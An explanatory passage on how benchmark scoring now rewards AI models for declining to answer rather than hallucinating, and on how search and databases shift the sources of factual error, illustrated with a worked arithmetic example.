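Commercial scoring has begun to change in the same direction. In the latest version of its Intelligence Index, a widely followed combined score, Artificial Analysis gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by making it decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's rise on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. The best net score on the original AA-Omniscience questions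 rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. Greater knowledge also contributed to that rise, so incentives can explain only part of it.

### What search changes

A model that can consult a database or search the web can answer questions about more facts than its weights can hold. The birthdays of all 8 billion people alive would take up about 8.5 gigabytes, which is less than an ordinary phone can store, though the names would need additional space. The weights would only need to encode how to find and read the right entry.

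A database also supplies the record that the weights may lack. If it lists every birthday the system is supposed to know and a name is absent, the system can decline to answer without guessing. Bloom filters rely on a second check of the same kind. A web search is less reliable than a closed list because it can miss a page that has the answer or return one about someone else with the same name.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improved results on a Google factuality benchmark that tests recall from memory against Wikipedia. It also reports that Google's own model ranked first.

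Search replaces one source of error with several. A search can return nothing useful, an outdated page or a false one. The model can misread a correct page, or skip the search because it wrongly treats its stored answer as reliable. The passage-based questions in the study by Nguyen and colleagues resemble a failed search, since the model is given text that does not contain the answer. The small models they tested often answered anyway.

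Suppose a system handles 100 questions about strangers and its search finds the right page for 90 of them. If the model reads 98% of those pages correctly, it gives about 88 right answers and 2 wrong ones. If it also answers 30% of the 10 questions with no page, about the average rate for unanswerable questions in that study, it adds 3 false answers. In this example, most of the false answers come from questions where the search failed and the model did not decline. Adding parameters to store more facts would be an indirect way to prevent them.
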